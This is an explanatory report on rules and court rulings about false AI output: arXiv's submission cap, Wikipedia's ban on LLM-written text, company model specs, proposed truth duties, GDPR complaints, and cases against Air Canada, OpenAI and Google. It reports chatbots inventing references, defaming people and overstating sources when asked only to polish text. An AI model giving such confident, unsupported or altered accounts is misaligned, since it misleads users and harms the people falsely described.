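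Avasthi (2026), a researcher, objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how many papers volunteers can read. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now reach in days a result that used to take months, and the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. These are real drawbacks, and the cap is a blunt way to improve quality because it delays a careful author's third paper while still letting a careless author's first two reach the moderators. In its favour, the cap doesn't require anyone to judge who used AI, and if moderators can't read the submissions, they can't enforce any other standard.

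Total submissions didn't fall at once. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it. The limit of two papers a month also doesn't affect most authors, because few write more than that.

### Wikipedia's ban on generated text

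English Wikipedia has banned most generated text from its articles. Since March 2026, its guideline on writing articles with large language models has stated that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the earlier version barred only the use of LLMs to write new articles from scratch, and that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it.

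Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages, under separate rules. The exception for suggested improvements, which resembles the proposal by Mittelstadt and colleagues, comes with a warning that a model may go beyond the request and change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. For example, a model asked to polish "The drug reduced symptoms in one small trial" might write "The drug reduces symptoms", which claims far more than the source.

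The ban suits Wikipedia because its content must already be verifiable in reliable sources. That is almost the same as requiring grounded text, so even a true statement fails the standard if it comes from a model's weights. Courts seldom need to go that far, since their main concern is whether a legal argument is right.

Wikipedia volunteers can quickly delete an article that contains obvious signs of unreviewed AI text. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* gives two such signs. One is a phrase addressed to the person who requested the text, such as "Here is your article about". The other is an invented or plainly irrelevant source, such as a paper on a beetle species in an article on computer science. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has also warned users who paste text that carries hidden data from a major chatbot.

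When an editor has added a lot of AI text to Wikipedia, checking each edit could take far longer than generating it did. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo a series of such edits without reviewing each one. The editor must have been blocked for AI use, have become inactive or have agreed to the clean-up, or other editors must have reached a consensus for removal. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text after reviewing all of it and its sources.

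Some good text will inevitably be lost along with the bad, but anyone who wants to keep a passage now has to find support for it, so volunteers no longer have to prove that support is missing. This division of labour is sensible, but a false accusation can create a great deal of work for an honest editor. Under the guideline on writing articles, style alone doesn't justify sanctions, because some people write like a language model.

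### What companies ask of their models and their customers

AI companies publish two kinds of rules, one for how their models should behave and another for what customers may do with them.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that models should express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision, and rank a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and convey no more confidence than it has. By that standard, Claude should not invent a source or present a guess as something it has read. The constitution also counts needless warnings and evasive answers to medical or legal questions as failures, because they deprive people of useful information.

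These are training goals, and a model can fall short of them, as Claude Fable 5.2's wrong answers on *AA-Omniscience* show. Neither document entitles a user to compensation for an invented reference. Only the company can enforce its rules, by changing the training.

AI companies' rules for customers place more of the responsibility on people. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some journalists reported that ChatGPT would therefore stop discussing health and law, but OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, and a person can still ask it about a rash and get an answer. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires businesses that offer advice to consumers in fields such as law, healthcare and finance to have a qualified professional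 review the output and to disclose that they use AI.

In a clinic that follows these rules, a doctor reviews the model's output before it reaches the patient, but someone who asks a chatbot at home has no such safeguard. In its terms of use, OpenAI tells users not to treat its models' output as their only source of factual information, which leaves the checking to them.

### Should the law require models to tell the truth?

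Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who had earlier advised scientists to supply their own facts, examine companies' duties in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They describe a harm they call careless speech, meaning confident answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or missing context. Each is too small to sue over, but together they may wear away shared knowledge. They find that European law requires truthfulness only from certain professions, sectors and public bodies, and that none of these duties clearly covers a general chatbot. They propose a legal duty for providers to design models that give truthful answers.

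The obvious objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true, and neither a government nor a company is a comfortable choice. Wachter and colleagues answer that the standards should come from open, democratic processes instead of decisions inside companies. This doesn't settle how a court would treat a disputed question in medicine or history. A duty to show a source for factual claims would be easier to apply, because a judge could check the source without ruling on the science. But a chatbot that cited the peer-reviewed article on bixonimania would have met that duty.

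European data protection law already requires personal data to be accurate, under Article 5 of the GDPR. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain answers. This difficulty is predictable, because the model's weights hold no separate entry to edit. A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who ChatGPT had falsely said was convicted of murdering his own children. The duty protects only living individuals, so it doesn't help companies or people with questions about history.

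The EU's AI Act gives little direct help to people harmed by a false answer. In the Munich case described below, the court found that the Act gave the injured companies only the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, alongside any remedies under other laws. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary guidance on generative AI in July 2024, which uses the term "confabulation" for confident false output. It recommends that organizations verify the sources and citations in a system's answers before releasing the system and while it is in use.

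### Who answers for a false statement?

Most of the binding decisions have come from courts applying older law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died sought compensation after the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada argued that he could have read the page and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments, finding that the customer had no reason to think one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

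In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over an answer from ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer falsely said that the host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. The court held that, because of ChatGPT's warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. It also held that Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

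Two publishing companies in Munich sued Google over an AI Overview that linked them to scams and subscription traps. The case depended on whether the overview's sources supported its statements. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's own autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the company name. On 28 May 2026, the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

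Google's defence was that a search engine only displays information from other people's pages, so it should be liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. German courts had long treated ordinary search results that way. The Munich court gave three reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement, which PPC Land sets out from the written judgment:

- The overview answered the query in its own words, beginning with "Yes", and added headings and advice that were not in the sources.
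- It contained claims found in none of the linked pages. The first page it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers at all.
- The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims, so without a claim against Google they would have had no adequate remedy.

The court gave most weight to the second reason. It also held that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. This comes close to a legal duty to run the kind of entailment check described earlier, at least once someone has objected. The court did not decide whether Google must check before anyone objects.

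Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that many people read only the answer, and that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could have refuted it. If users had to verify every link, that "would significantly diminish the very utility of the feature". This is a good answer to any company that advertises a product as saving time but relies on users to check its output. Google has nevertheless repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

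The Georgia and Munich decisions are easier to reconcile because their facts differed. In Georgia, ChatGPT had warned its user about errors, and he didn't believe the statement. In Munich, the overview carried no warning in its text, and anyone who searched for the company might see it. Walters also wanted damages, while the publishers wanted the statements to stop.

The Munich court did not hold Google liable for the unsupported statement that the publishers worked with a debt collector. It did not consider the statement damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Earlier, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Courts therefore protect people against harmful falsehoods, but not against true answers that have no source.

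A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to Google's AI answers, which named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court found that the answers largely repeated the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. It concluded that users would see the answers as search information, so Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. SKW Schwarz considers the two decisions compatible, and the facts support this. A court is more likely to treat an answer as the company's own the further it departs from its sources.

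Another firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It warns that companies liable for every generated sentence may suppress too much, and argues that they should instead have to investigate complaints and correct errors. A search company that feared lawsuits might, for example, block summaries of well-founded complaints about a dishonest business. But a duty that begins with a complaint protects only people who know what a chatbot has written about them. The publishers could find the overview by searching for their name, whereas a person may never learn of a false statement made about them in someone else's private chat. The Munich decision is not final, and Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal.

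### Have better models made these limits unnecessary?

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is far less accurate than current models. Their advice was conditional, calling models unscientific for as long as the models are cut off from facts and cannot express real uncertainty. Models that can search and are better trained to abstain from answering have now partly overcome these limits, so a blanket rule against asking models questions is harder to defend than it was in 2023.

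Invented references have become rarer in specialized tools. Tay tested 100 references from AI research tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code, and concluded that such tools almost never invent references. The remaining faults are small errors in reference details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. In *HalluHard*, models that could search also misreported papers more often than they gave bad references.

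As tools stop inventing references, careless authors become harder to catch under arXiv's rule, even though their papers still contain unsupported claims. An invented reference is incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked, but a misreported paper could also come from a careful author who misread it.

A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. If submissions double and the share with an unsupported claim falls by half, moderators face as many bad papers as before and have to find them among twice as many submissions.

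As models improve, Wikipedia's ban excludes more text that would have passed a check. A duty to verify what one signs does not have this drawback. If a model's citations were nearly always right, a lawyer would still spend a minute or two looking up each case, and would rarely have to answer to a judge for citing one that didn't exist.
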